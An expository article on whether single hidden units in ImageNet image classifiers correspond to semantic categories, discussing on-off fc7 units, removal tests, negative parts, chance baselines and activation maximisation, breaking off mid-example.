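# Do single hidden units in image classifiers match semantic categories, and what do the units that match none show?

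## Hidden units, fully connected layers and the categories of ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list. Many are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of simple elements called units. The best-studied example is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet's last layer has one unit for each class. The units in the layers before it are called hidden units. Training adjusts them to make the labels more accurate, but nobody specifies what each one should respond to.

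Some hidden units may respond to things that people have a word for, such as animals, dogs or bells. If most units did, a researcher could understand a network by listing what each unit detects. If few do, the network must use combinations of units to separate animals from other things, and the list would miss them.

### What a unit computes

A unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In AlexNet's hidden layers one more step follows, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns any negative result into zero:

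output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and the bias. If the bias is strongly negative, the unit outputs zero unless the weighted inputs add up to more than the bias's magnitude.

Because of the ReLU, every unit outputs either zero or a positive number for each photograph, and the split can be lopsided. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran 721,536 correctly classified photographs through AlexNet and found one hidden unit that output exactly zero for 596,734 of them. Wu, Lin and Tang worked with a network whose units are only on or off, but in an ordinary network the size of a nonzero output also matters, so a researcher who wants to say that a unit "fires" has to pick a threshold.

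AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, called fc6, fc7 and fc8. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes the computation. The convolutional part outputs 256 numbers at each position of a 6 by 6 grid, or 9,216 in total. Layer fc6 multiplies these by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 9,216 columns, adds 4,096 biases and applies the ReLU; each row of the matrix holds the weights of one unit. Layer fc7 does the same with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Layer fc8 computes 1,000 scores, one per class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

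These matrices hold most of the network's weights; the layers below fc6 hold only 6% of the parameters that Girshick and colleagues counted. Yet when they used AlexNet's outputs to find 20 kinds of object in photographs, without retraining it for the task, the last convolutional outputs scored 44.2 on the standard measure, against 46.2 for fc6 and 44.7 for fc7. The fully connected layers seem mostly to recombine features that the convolutional layers have already computed, which is a reason to expect that their units won't neatly match object categories.

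### Why a fully connected unit has no place in the image

A convolutional unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map. Each point on the map corresponds to a region of the image, called its receptive field. A researcher can lay the map over the image and see what lies under the high values. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this by scaling each unit's map to the size of the image, keeping the highest values and measuring their overlap with regions labelled, for example, "lamp" or "leg".

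No method of this kind works directly for fc6 or fc7. Fully connected layers "throw away spatial coordinates", as Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) put it in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. An fc6 unit has separate weights for each of the 36 grid positions, so its output can depend on where something appears. But it adds its weighted inputs into one number, and nobody can recover the position from the sum. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), which applied Network Dissection to breast X-rays, states that the method covers convolutional layers only.

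Long and colleagues showed a method that partly gets around this. They treated a fully connected layer as a convolution whose window covers its whole input, then slid it over a larger picture. AlexNet then produces a 10 by 10 grid of outputs from a 500 by 500 pixel photograph. Each cell still summarises a window as large as the network's original input, so the grid shows which window excited the unit but not which object in it.

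In practice, the evidence about an fc6 or fc7 unit consists of whole photographs. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) collected the images that most strongly activated various hidden units, using patches for convolutional units but whole images for fully connected ones. A photograph's class label is a rough guide to its content. Nguyen and colleagues found that the "fishing reel" photographs included close-ups of reels, reels lying next to fish, and people holding rods in front of a lake. A unit that activates for this class could be responding to any of these.

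### Where the 1,000 classes come from

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, an English database that groups words of the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges them from general to specific, so that "whippet" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the competition's organisers chose 1,000 of ImageNet's 21,841 synsets. They allowed no class to be an ancestor of another, so "dog" could not appear beside "whippet". For 2012 they also replaced 90 of the earlier classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. The network trains on about 1.28 million photographs, and researchers test it on a validation set of another 50,000, with 50 per class.

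ImageNet's broad categories, such as "animal", are groups of classes. No training photograph is labelled "animal" and no output unit represents it, so if a hidden unit responds to animals in general, training produced that response without using the category as a target. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, counts 860 groups above the 1,000 classes, with seven at the top level. Two of the seven, artefacts and animals, contain 95% of the images. Of the images in these two groups, 55% are of artefacts and 45% are of animals.

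The division between animals and artefacts is so coarse that some units will match it by chance. If a unit responded to two classes drawn at random, both would be animals or both would be artefacts a little under half the time. With five random classes, all five would fall in the same category about one time in twenty. A response to a handful of animals and no artefacts is therefore weak evidence by itself that a unit matches a category, but the evidence is strong if the unit responds to fifty animal classes and no artefacts.

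The hierarchy is also an imperfect record of the groups that people see. *BREEDS* (2020), which used it to build test sets, notes that WordNet arranges word meanings rather than objects. Its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch, and the researchers had to regroup the classes by hand to suit visual recognition. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. But people appear in photographs from many other classes, including fishing reels. Judged by class labels alone, a unit that responded reliably to people would therefore seem to respond to a mix of unrelated classes.

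### The network as a whole separates natural objects from artefacts

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell counts how often the network gave that prediction for that class. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, computed these matrices for several publicly available ImageNet networks and reordered the rows and columns to put classes that the networks confused next to each other. Two large blocks appeared along the diagonal, one for natural objects such as animals and plants and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. More than 98% of all errors fell within these blocks, compared with about half if errors were random.

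The networks had no information about the hierarchy. In AlexNet, the blocks were visible after one pass through the training data, and smaller blocks emerged inside them later. Alsallakh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual layers and found that even early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the final layer. This suggests that the groups are easy to tell apart visually. Natural objects and artefacts differ in shape, texture and setting, and a network can use these differences without anything like a concept of an animal.

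Doimo reached a compatible result without looking at errors. He treated the outputs of a whole layer as the coordinates of a point, one point per photograph, and looked for clusters of points. In ResNet152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, 90,000 photographs from 300 classes formed a single cluster in the early layers. At layer 97 there were two, one of animals and one of objects. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), an earlier paper on the same work, reports that two large clusters still dominate layer 142 and that many smaller ones have formed by layer 148, some for groups of similar classes and some for single classes such as piggy banks.

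These results do not show whether any single unit represents the division. Doimo's method uses only the distances between points. Rotating the whole cloud of points preserves those distances but replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in the layer. Accuracy doesn't answer the question either, because, as Bau and colleagues note, one can rotate a layer and build the reverse rotation into the next layer without changing the network's answers. Two networks could therefore make identical errors even if only one of them had a clean animal unit.

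Alsallakh and colleagues took a first look at single units in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. For each unit and each group of classes, they divided the lower quartile of the unit's responses inside the group by the upper quartile of its responses outside it. A high ratio means that the unit responds consistently strongly to the group and weakly to everything else. Some units in a late layer distinguished wheeled vehicles well. Others responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because the two have similar poses in photographs. They found no unit that clearly distinguished the group "devices". These were convolutional units, but they show the range of outcomes to expect.

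### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Whether a unit counts as matching a category can depend on how the match is measured. For a given unit, category and activation threshold, the hit rate is the share of the category's images that push the unit above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do so. Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that belong to the category.

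Suppose a researcher tests a unit that responds to whippets on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 of which show whippets.

| Threshold | Whippets above it | Other images above it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Low | 45 | 5,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |

With the high threshold the unit looks like a perfect whippet detector, provided one does not ask about the 30 whippets it missed. With the low threshold it finds nearly all of them, and more than 99% of the images that activate it show something else. A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds modest, but other images outnumber whippets by about a thousand to one. The case is not far-fetched. Gale and colleagues describe an fc6 unit whose 60 strongest images included 59 monarch butterflies, out of 1,241 monarchs in their data, so its precision was 98% and its hit rate about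 5%. (Some of the "false alarm rates" in their results are really 100% minus the precision. For the whippet unit at the low threshold that figure would be 99.1%, where the false-alarm rate is 10%.)

At the high threshold, all 20 of the unit's images show dogs, so its precision is 100% for both "dog" and "animal". But the validation set has about 6,000 dogs and roughly 20,000 animals, so the hit rates are only 0.3% and 0.1%. The unit fires only for animals at this threshold, but it misses nearly all of them, so it isn't an animal unit in any useful sense. High precision is also easier to achieve for large categories, since a unit that fired at random would have a precision of about 40% for "animal" and 0.1% for "whippet".

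### One unit per category, or a pattern over many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished two ways a network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, or distributed code, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

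*Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* (Masquelier and Kheradpisheh, 2018) distinguishes the two schemes by what an observer can infer from a single unit. Under a local code, one unit is enough to identify the category, while under a distributed code one unit's response is ambiguous and only several units together identify it. In the whippet example, a local code implies that some threshold gives both a high hit rate and high precision. Neuroscientists call a unit that meets this standard perfectly for one object a grandmother cell. A distributed code implies that no threshold will do, because a strict one misses most whippets and a lenient one includes many images of other things. Under a local code, several units may still respond to the same category as spare copies, so finding many whippet units would not count against it.

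Training forces a local code on fc8, where each unit must respond most to its own class, but not on fc6 or fc7. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) states that when independent concepts outnumber units, some must share units. The ImageNet categories do not reach that limit in fc6 or fc7, because each layer has 4,096 units and the 1,000 classes and the 860 WordNet groups above them total 1,860. Either layer could in principle have a separate unit for every class and group, with more than half its units left over. It is much less clear whether either has enough units for all the textures, parts, poses and backgrounds that help to tell the classes apart.

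The two codes can also coexist at different levels of the hierarchy. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of apes: the patterns for chimpanzee, gorilla and gibbon could be identical over one group of units, which would represent the type "ape", and differ over another group. No single unit in such a network would identify a chimpanzee, but the activity of a unit in the shared group could closely match the category of apes. A failure to find whippet units in fc6 would therefore not rule out dog units or animal units, so each level needs its own test. Girshick and colleagues suspected a different kind of mixture after looking at units in the last convolutional outputs of an AlexNet they had retrained for object detection. A few units seemed tuned to a class, such as people, and the rest to shapes, colours and materials that many classes share. One unit they displayed responded to both dog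 faces and arrays of dots.

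## A network with on-off units: which classes switch each unit on

An ordinary hidden unit's output is a matter of degree, so the list of classes it responds to depends on the threshold a researcher picks. In 2015 Wu, Lin and Tang avoided this problem by training a version of AlexNet in which every unit of fc7, the last hidden layer, ends up with only two possible outputs, zero and one. They could then measure how often photographs of each ImageNet class switched each unit on. Their main aim was to save memory and computing time, and only a short part of their paper covers what the units respond to, but it is still the most direct test of whether single units match categories.

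### Training units that are either on or off

A unit with a hard threshold outputs one if its weighted sum is above zero and zero otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot train such a unit directly. The method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A tiny change in the weights of a hard-threshold unit almost never changes its output, so the calculated effect is zero and the weights don't change.

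Wu, Lin and Tang therefore started with a gentler function and steepened it during training. If y is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, the output is

f(y) = min(max(ky + 0.5, 0), 1)

This is a ramp whose output is zero when y is below −0.5/k, rises linearly with slope k until y reaches 0.5/k, and is one above that. Training starts with k = 1, where a y of 0.2 gives an output of 0.7. At k = 10, the ramp runs only from −0.05 to 0.05, so the same y gives an output of one. As k grows, the ramp approaches a step at y = 0.

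Training adjusts k along with the weights. The researchers added a penalty of −log|k| to the training loss. The penalty falls as k rises, so gradient descent pushes towards steeper ramps. Its derivative is −1/k, so the push weakens as the ramp steepens. If the penalty has weight λ and nothing else acts on k, each training step raises k by about λ/k, and over a long run k grows with the square root of the number of steps.

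The fading push keeps training stable. A steep ramp is hard to train for much the same reason as a step. The unit learns from a photograph only if the photograph's y falls on the slope, and few photographs do when the slope is narrow. The researchers also tried penalties of 1/|k| and 1/k², and neither worked better than the logarithm.

The researchers trained the network in two phases. In the first, a weak penalty let training focus on accuracy, and 70% to 90% of the outputs still became zero or one. In the second, a much stronger penalty pushed the remaining outputs to zero or one. At test time, the researchers replaced each ramp with a true step function.

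### What the on-off layer costs in accuracy

The table gives the ImageNet results for different versions of the last hidden layer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the network ranks the correct class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct class among the first five.

| Last hidden layer | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU outputs | 56.66% | 79.92% |
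| ReLU outputs, thresholded | 53.67% | 77.86% |
| ReLU outputs, thresholded, with the output layer retrained | 54.06% | 78.15% |
| Ramps after the first phase | 56.22% | 79.54% |
| The same, replaced with steps | 54.69% | 78.13% |
| Ramps after the second phase | 56.23% | 79.53% |
| The same, replaced with steps | 56.13% | 79.45% |

The finished on-off layer lowers top-1 accuracy by about half a percentage point. Thresholding the ordinary network, as other researchers had already done with ReLU features, lowers it by three points, and retraining the output layer recovers little of that loss. The second phase of training also helps, since switching from ramps to steps lowers accuracy by 1.5 points before that phase and by only 0.1 points after it.

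The gap was far larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Thresholding an ordinary network cut its accuracy from 75.40% to 38.04%, while the on-off version reached 75.76%. An ordinary network can evidently store a lot of information in how strongly its units respond, and the amount varies from one network to another. The on-off layer passes only 4,096 zeros and ones to the output layer, so a record of which photographs switch a unit on describes that unit's output completely. For a ReLU unit, the same record would leave out the strength of the response.

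Making every layer binary, however, reduced top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 55.10% to 43.33%, and doubling the number of channels in each layer brought it back only to 49.51%. When the researchers compared networks with different numbers of binary layers, fc7 was one of three layers they could convert without any loss of accuracy.

### How often each class switches each unit on

The researchers next averaged each fc7 unit's output over the photographs of each class. Since every output is zero or one, the average is the share of the class's photographs that switch the unit on. The averages form a table with 1,000 rows, one per class, and 4,096 columns, one per unit. For example, if a unit's column has 1.00 for whippets, 0.00 for goldfinches and 0.47 for canoes, then all of the whippet photographs switch the unit on, none of the goldfinch photographs do, and about half of the canoe photographs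 do.

For some units, Wu, Lin and Tang found what they called positive classes, whose photographs all switch the unit on, and negative classes, whose photographs all leave it off. The remaining classes are ambiguous. In the example, whippet is a positive class, goldfinch a negative class and canoe an ambiguous one.

In practice "all" has to mean "almost all", if only because ImageNet's labels contain mistakes. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists check the 13,450 validation images from the 269 classes of wild animals, and found that 12% had the wrong label, an average of six in every class of 50. A unit that recognised one species perfectly would therefore still seem to miss a few images labelled as that species and respond to a few labelled as something else. Wrong labels should affect a unit for animals in general less, because a mislabelled animal has probably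 been given the name of another animal.

A single unit can separate its positive classes from its negative ones. Subtracting 0.5 from the unit's output turns "on" into +0.5 and "off" into −0.5. Multiplying the result by a weight of 1 for each positive class, −1 for each negative class and 0 for each ambiguous class gives the class scores. Positive classes therefore score highest when the unit is on and lowest when it is off, and ambiguous classes always score 0.

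This classifier cannot distinguish between two positive classes because it always gives them equal scores. A network needs at least ten on-off units to give each of 1,000 classes its own pattern, since nine units have only 512 combinations. The network therefore needs to split the classes in many different ways, and a split can be useful even if people have no names for the two groups.

The researchers displayed the columns of four units. One column separates animals from artefacts, and another separates dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. These two units are aligned, because a person who reads each unit's two lists of classes can name both groups. The other two columns have positive and negative classes that are just as definite, but neither list forms an obvious category, so judging from the class labels alone, these units are unaligned.

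Whether the unit that separates dogs from birds, fish and reptiles is a dog unit also depends on what it does for vehicles, tools and food, because these animals make up fewer than a quarter of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) counted the classes under each branch of WordNet and found 118 classes of dog. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorted the 1,000 classes by hand into 11 broad groups, with 59 classes of birds and 60 of reptiles, fish and amphibians.

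About 42% of fc7 outputs are one, so a photograph switches on some 1,700 of the 4,096 units on average. If this unit has average activity, it is on for as many photographs as 420 classes contain. Even if it responds to every dog, its precision for dogs is then only 118 in 420, or 28%. It would be a poor dog detector, although it would tell dogs from birds perfectly. Average activity would suit an animal detector better, since a perfect one would be on for about 40% of photographs.

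Four columns out of 4,096 show that both aligned and unaligned units exist. They don't show how common either kind is, because the researchers chose which columns to display and did not count the aligned units in the layer. Even if only one unit in a hundred were aligned, the researchers would have had about 41 to choose from.

### Removing parts of a photograph until the unit flips

An unaligned unit might still respond to something simple that the class labels do not cover. To look for it, Wu, Lin and Tang borrowed a method from research on scene recognition. They took one random photograph from each of a unit's positive and negative classes and divided it into segments along its edges, regions and corners. They then removed segments greedily, choosing the best one to remove at each step without revisiting earlier choices, until the unit's output flipped. The fragment left at that point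 shows roughly how little of the photograph is enough to keep the unit in its original state.

An on-off unit suits this test well because the test can stop when the unit flips. With an ordinary unit, someone would have to decide how large a drop in the response counts as losing it.

The researchers showed fragments for seven units, with six positive and six negative classes for each, and described what the fragments had in common. Some units seemed to respond to high-level content such as dogs, animals or car wheels. For other units, the fragments shared a low-level pattern, such as repetition, a square shape or a rugged texture.

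The unit they labelled "wings" is the most instructive. Its fragments included the wings of butterflies and geese, but also parts of mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. The fragments suggest that these classes share an outline that spreads and tapers like a wing, and that the unit responds to this outline wherever it occurs. On this reading, the unit is unaligned only because it groups things by shape, whereas ImageNet and WordNet group them by what they are.

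It is unclear how well the evidence supports this reading. The researchers saw the fragments before they wrote the descriptions, and people can easily find a resemblance among six pictures when they are free to choose the words. "Wing", for example, fits a mountain only loosely. A stricter test would give the description to people who had not seen the fragments and ask them to predict which new photographs switch the unit on. One photograph per class is also limited evidence about a class whose photographs vary as much as those of fishing reels do.

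The removal procedure has its own weaknesses. Removing segments in a different order could leave a different fragment, because either of two parts may be enough to keep the unit in its state. A photograph with most of its segments missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the unit may flip because of the gaps rather than the loss of what was there. The test also treats "on" and "off" differently, because removing every segment leaves a blank image, for which the unit is either on or off. If it is off, a photograph from a negative class could lose all its segments without the unit ever switching on, because no part of it holds the unit off.

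### Units that respond to what is missing

In some cases there was such a part. Wu, Lin and Tang found that dog faces helped to switch some units on and keep others off. Computer vision researchers already called parts whose presence counts against a class "negative parts". Earlier work had proposed using them in classifiers, but in this network they emerged in training without being designed in.

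The ramp function's symmetry, f(−y) = 1 − f(y), makes this less surprising. Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its weights turns the unit on exactly when it used to be off. The next layer can cancel the change by reversing its own weights from that unit and adjusting its biases. A unit that is on for dogs and a unit that is off for dogs are therefore equally good for the network, so a description of a unit has to cover both the classes that switch it on and those that switch it off. ReLU units lack this symmetry because they output zero for every negative y and a graded response for positive y.

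A unit can output zero either because nothing in the photograph excites it or because something in the photograph suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give a definition that separates the two cases: a unit encodes the absence of a concept, for a given image, if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation. They also show how such a unit can arise in a network. It needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive input, such as another concept, to switch it on when the first concept is missing.

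A small example shows what this can do to a list of classes. Suppose that one earlier unit detects fur and another detects dog faces, each with an output of zero or one, and that an on-off unit computes

y = fur − 2 × dog face − 0.5

A photograph of a furry animal other than a dog gives y = 0.5, so the unit is on. A dog gives y = 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, and a canoe, which has neither fur nor a dog's face, gives y = −0.5, so the unit is off for both. The unit's negative classes would include dogs and canoes but not cats. No familiar category fits that list, even though the unit follows a simple rule and turns on for fur without dog faces.

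Removing segments from the photographs separates the dogs, which suppress the unit, from the canoes, which only fail to excite it. The class table doesn't show this difference. If the dog's face is removed and its fur stays, y rises to 0.5 and the unit switches on. Removing any part of the canoe photograph would not switch it on. By comparing a photograph with and without one of its parts, Wu, Lin and Tang in effect applied the definition that Hesse and colleagues wrote down 11 years later, though the hole itself may affect the unit.

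Methods based only on what excites a unit can miss half of its rule. Hesse and colleagues showed this with a tiny hand-built network modelled on the motion detectors of fruit flies. One of its outputs was the amount of left-to-right motion minus the amount of right-to-left motion. The inputs that activated this output most strongly showed left-to-right motion, with no sign that motion the other way mattered. It took the inputs that activated it least to reveal that right-to-left motion reduced the output.

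They consider absences especially relevant to fine distinctions in image classifiers. A network can recognise an Irish setter partly by its snout and feet and partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so dog faces are often useful as evidence against a class.

### Would random lists look just as tidy?

Among 4,096 units, some will have lists of classes that all belong to one category, even if the units have nothing to do with categories. The number of such lists depends on their length. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* counts 398 animals and 522 artefacts among the 1,000 classes. If a unit's positive classes were random draws, each would be an animal with probability 0.398, and a list of n classes would consist entirely of animals with probability 0.398ⁿ. Multiplying by 4,096 gives the expected number of such units in the layer. The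 last column repeats the calculation with a share of 45% to show how much the result depends on the share.

| Positive classes in the list | Expected all-animal units if 39.8% of classes are animals | Expected if 45% are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 76 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

Chance alone would therefore produce dozens of units with five positive classes, all of them animals, but it would be very unlikely to produce one with 20, all animals. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact share of animals among the classes.

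A second pure list strengthens the case. The probability that five positive classes are all animals and five negative classes are all artefacts, or the other way round, is 2 × 0.398⁵ × 0.522⁵, so we would expect about three such units in the layer by chance. With six classes on each side, as many as the researchers displayed for each unit in the removal test, the expected number drops to 0.7. That figure applies only if the six are the whole list or a random sample of it, not the clearest examples picked from a longer list.

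For smaller categories, shorter lists are enough. By chance, we would expect only 0.09 units to have a list of five dogs, so even one would be some evidence. But a person reading thousands of lists would also notice five birds or five vehicles. We can roughly correct for this by adding up the probabilities that five random classes all fall into the same one of the 11 groups in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, which gives about one unit in the layer by chance. Anyone who accepted every group in WordNet, or made up categories while reading, would find more.

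All of these figures are calculated as if the classes in a list were separate draws, which they are not. Alsallakh and colleagues found that when they put the classes in WordNet order, the same blocks appeared as in their matrices of confused classes. A network tends to respond similarly to classes that are close in WordNet, so a unit that is on for one spaniel will usually be on for another. If a list has 20 animals, 15 of them dog breeds, and units are always on for either all of those breeds or none, the breeds amount to a single draw. The list is then only as surprising as one with six animals, and chance would produce about 16 such units rather than 0.00004. The strength of the evidence from a long list therefore depends on how varied it is, and 20 animals that include snails, herons and zebras are much stronger evidence than 20 terriers and hounds.

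Even a long and varied list rules out only the explanation that the classes came together at random. It does not show that the unit represents animals as such, because a unit that responded only to a difference in texture, shape or setting could also separate many animals from many artefacts.

The split between dogs and birds is open to the same doubt. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) describes a task in which a network classifies photographs as dogs or birds, using 63 ImageNet classes of hunting dogs and 59 of birds. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reached 95% accuracy after training on just 10,000 photographs, so the difference must be easy to detect. This means that a unit can separate dogs from birds without an elaborate representation of a dog, although the result came from a whole network and does not prove that one texture is enough.

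Atypical classes could show whether a unit separates animals from artefacts or just responds to a visible feature such as fur. Teddy bears are artefacts with fur, and snakes are animals without it. If a unit that seems to switch on for animals is on for teddy bears and off for snakes, it responds to fur. If it is off for teddy bears and on for snakes, fur alone cannot explain the pattern, though another visible feature might. An average over all the animals would hide such cases, so each class has to be checked separately in the unit's column.

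### Whether on-off training changes what the units respond to

Wu, Lin and Tang stressed that their network learns a different representation from an ordinary network, rather than simply thresholding its units. AlexNet's usual fc7 outputs are sparse, with most of them zero for any given photograph, while in the on-off network 42% are one. A unit that is on for two photographs in five can divide the classes into large groups, such as animals and artefacts, whereas a sparse unit is on for too few photographs to include all animals. Broad splits may therefore be more common in the on-off network than in the AlexNet that most other researchers have studied.

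More recently, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of unit directly in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*. They trained networks with a smooth stand-in for the step, σ(α₁ tanh(α₀x)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α₀ and α₁ set the curve's shape. The slope is α₀α₁/4 at x = 0 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−2α₀|x|) far from zero. A small α₀ and a large α₁ therefore make the curve steep in the middle and let its slope fade slowly on either side, so inputs far from zero still contribute to training, whereas they contribute nothing with the ramp of Wu, Lin and Tang.

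As in the 2015 experiment, Park and colleagues used the function in the last hidden layer and replaced it with a true step at test time. The loss in accuracy has nearly disappeared since then. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet scored 72.2% with on-off units and 72.1% without them. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 86.6% with them and 86.7% without.

They then measured how consistently the photographs of one class switch a unit on. For the class "deer" in CIFAR-10, nearly all units in the on-off network were either on for almost every deer or off for almost every deer, with about half of the units in each group. For comparison, they thresholded the units of an ordinary network so that each was on equally often. Many of these units were on for some deer and off for others.

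For each unit, a simple model was trained to predict whether the unit was on, given only the true class of the photograph. In the on-off network, the predictions were right 96.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In an ordinary network whose units were thresholded at the median, the figures were 88.4% and 70.8%.

So training with on-off units itself makes classes more consistent. Some classes in the 2015 table are probably clearly positive or negative because of the activation function, and applying a threshold to ordinary fc7 units would make more classes ambiguous. The drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 also suggests that ambiguity grows with the number of classes, and ImageNet has ten times as many as CIFAR-100.

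Half of the units are on for deer, so the network uses a distributed rather than a local code, representing a deer by a pattern across the whole layer. Each unit's response to deer is almost perfectly predictable, but a unit can respond consistently to every class without being specific to any of them.

Park and colleagues also tried using a language model instead of a person to name the groups. They trained a vision transformer on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. For each unit they tested, they gave the language model the names of the species that switched the unit on and those that left it off, but no photographs. For one unit, it described the first group as woodland birds that forage on the ground and the second as aquatic and aerial birds. For other units, it identified bill shape, how open the habitat is, how the bird catches its food, and yellow plumage.

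These names are more specific than "dogs" or "animals", but the evidence for them is weaker than for the fragments of 2015. A bird's bill, habitat and diet are related, so lists of species that differ in one will often differ in the others, and we can't tell from species names alone which of them the network uses. A photograph of a bird on a branch gives the network little information about how the bird catches its food. The language model described one unit in terms of how the bill captures or extracts food, but the accompanying account of why a wren leaves the unit off cites the wren's preference for dense, brushy habitats. A simple control would be to give the language model two random lists of species. A model asked what distinguishes two groups will usually give an answer, so its answers for real units mean little unless they fit better than its answers for random lists.

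## Units that respond to turtles, divers, bells and trucks

A list of classes can show that a unit matches no familiar category without showing what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out by synthesizing images that strongly excite a chosen unit in CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet with ordinary ReLU units. The images for hidden units in fc6 and fc7 often looked like unrelated objects fused together. They looked most closely at an fc6 unit whose image resembles a turtle wearing goggles.

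### Computing an image that excites a unit

Their technique, activation maximisation, uses the same kind of calculation as gradient descent, but changes the image instead of the network's weights. A program starts from an image, often random noise, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats this many times.

On its own, this procedure produces images that excite the unit but that people can't recognise, because natural-looking images are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Researchers therefore search for the image x that maximises

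a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's output and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. Nguyen and colleagues relied mainly on total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low removes fine noise but preserves sharp edges.

A single image is a poor summary of a unit that responds to several kinds of picture. The output unit for bell peppers has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open. Earlier methods often mixed the colours and parts of these different kinds in one image. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a separate image for each kind, or "facet".

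### Ten starting images for each unit

Their method, multifaceted feature visualisation, changes where the search starts. For a unit in fc6 or fc7 it works as follows:

1. Run ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through the network and keep the 1,000 that activate the unit most.
2. For each of these, record the outputs of all 4,096 units in the same layer. These numbers are the photograph's code.
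3. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep photographs with similar codes close together.
5. Divide the map into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm.
6. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
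7. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

Each average is a blur that shows the typical colours and rough layout of its cluster. The researchers set the number of clusters to ten by hand, and k-means returns that many regardless of how many kinds of image the unit responds to. They considered finding the true number automatically an open problem.

The method worked well for output units. For the "movie theater" unit, it produced images of rows of seats and of the building's front at night when it started from different clusters of training photographs.

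### The "something underwater" unit

Nguyen and colleagues found turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks among the 15 photographs that most activated one fc6 unit. They suggested that "something underwater" might describe the unit best. That description covers animals that WordNet separates, since it groups turtles with reptiles and whales with mammals, but a person could still use it to predict which images activate the unit.

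The interpretation was less convincing with the larger set of photographs, where the clusters for this unit also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Yet the synthetic images hardly varied. The search produced much the same turtle with goggles whether it started from an average of faces or of automobiles. Another fc6 unit gave a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub from every starting point. For some units, the search converged on a more coherent picture, such as an arch or a bird resembling a quail.

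Convergence alone is weak evidence that a unit has a single preferred object, because earlier researchers who ran activation maximisation from many random images usually got the same result. The hybrid result is more informative, because the method does not always produce hybrids. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues blended two ostrich photographs from different clusters, one of heads against the sky and one of birds on a distant plain. Starting from the blend, activation maximisation for the ostrich output unit produced one kind of scene or the other rather than a mixture.

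A hybrid can arise simply because a unit adds up its inputs. Suppose that earlier units detect shells and goggles, each with an output between zero and one, and that an fc6 unit computes

output = max(0, 3 × shell + 3 × goggles − 1)

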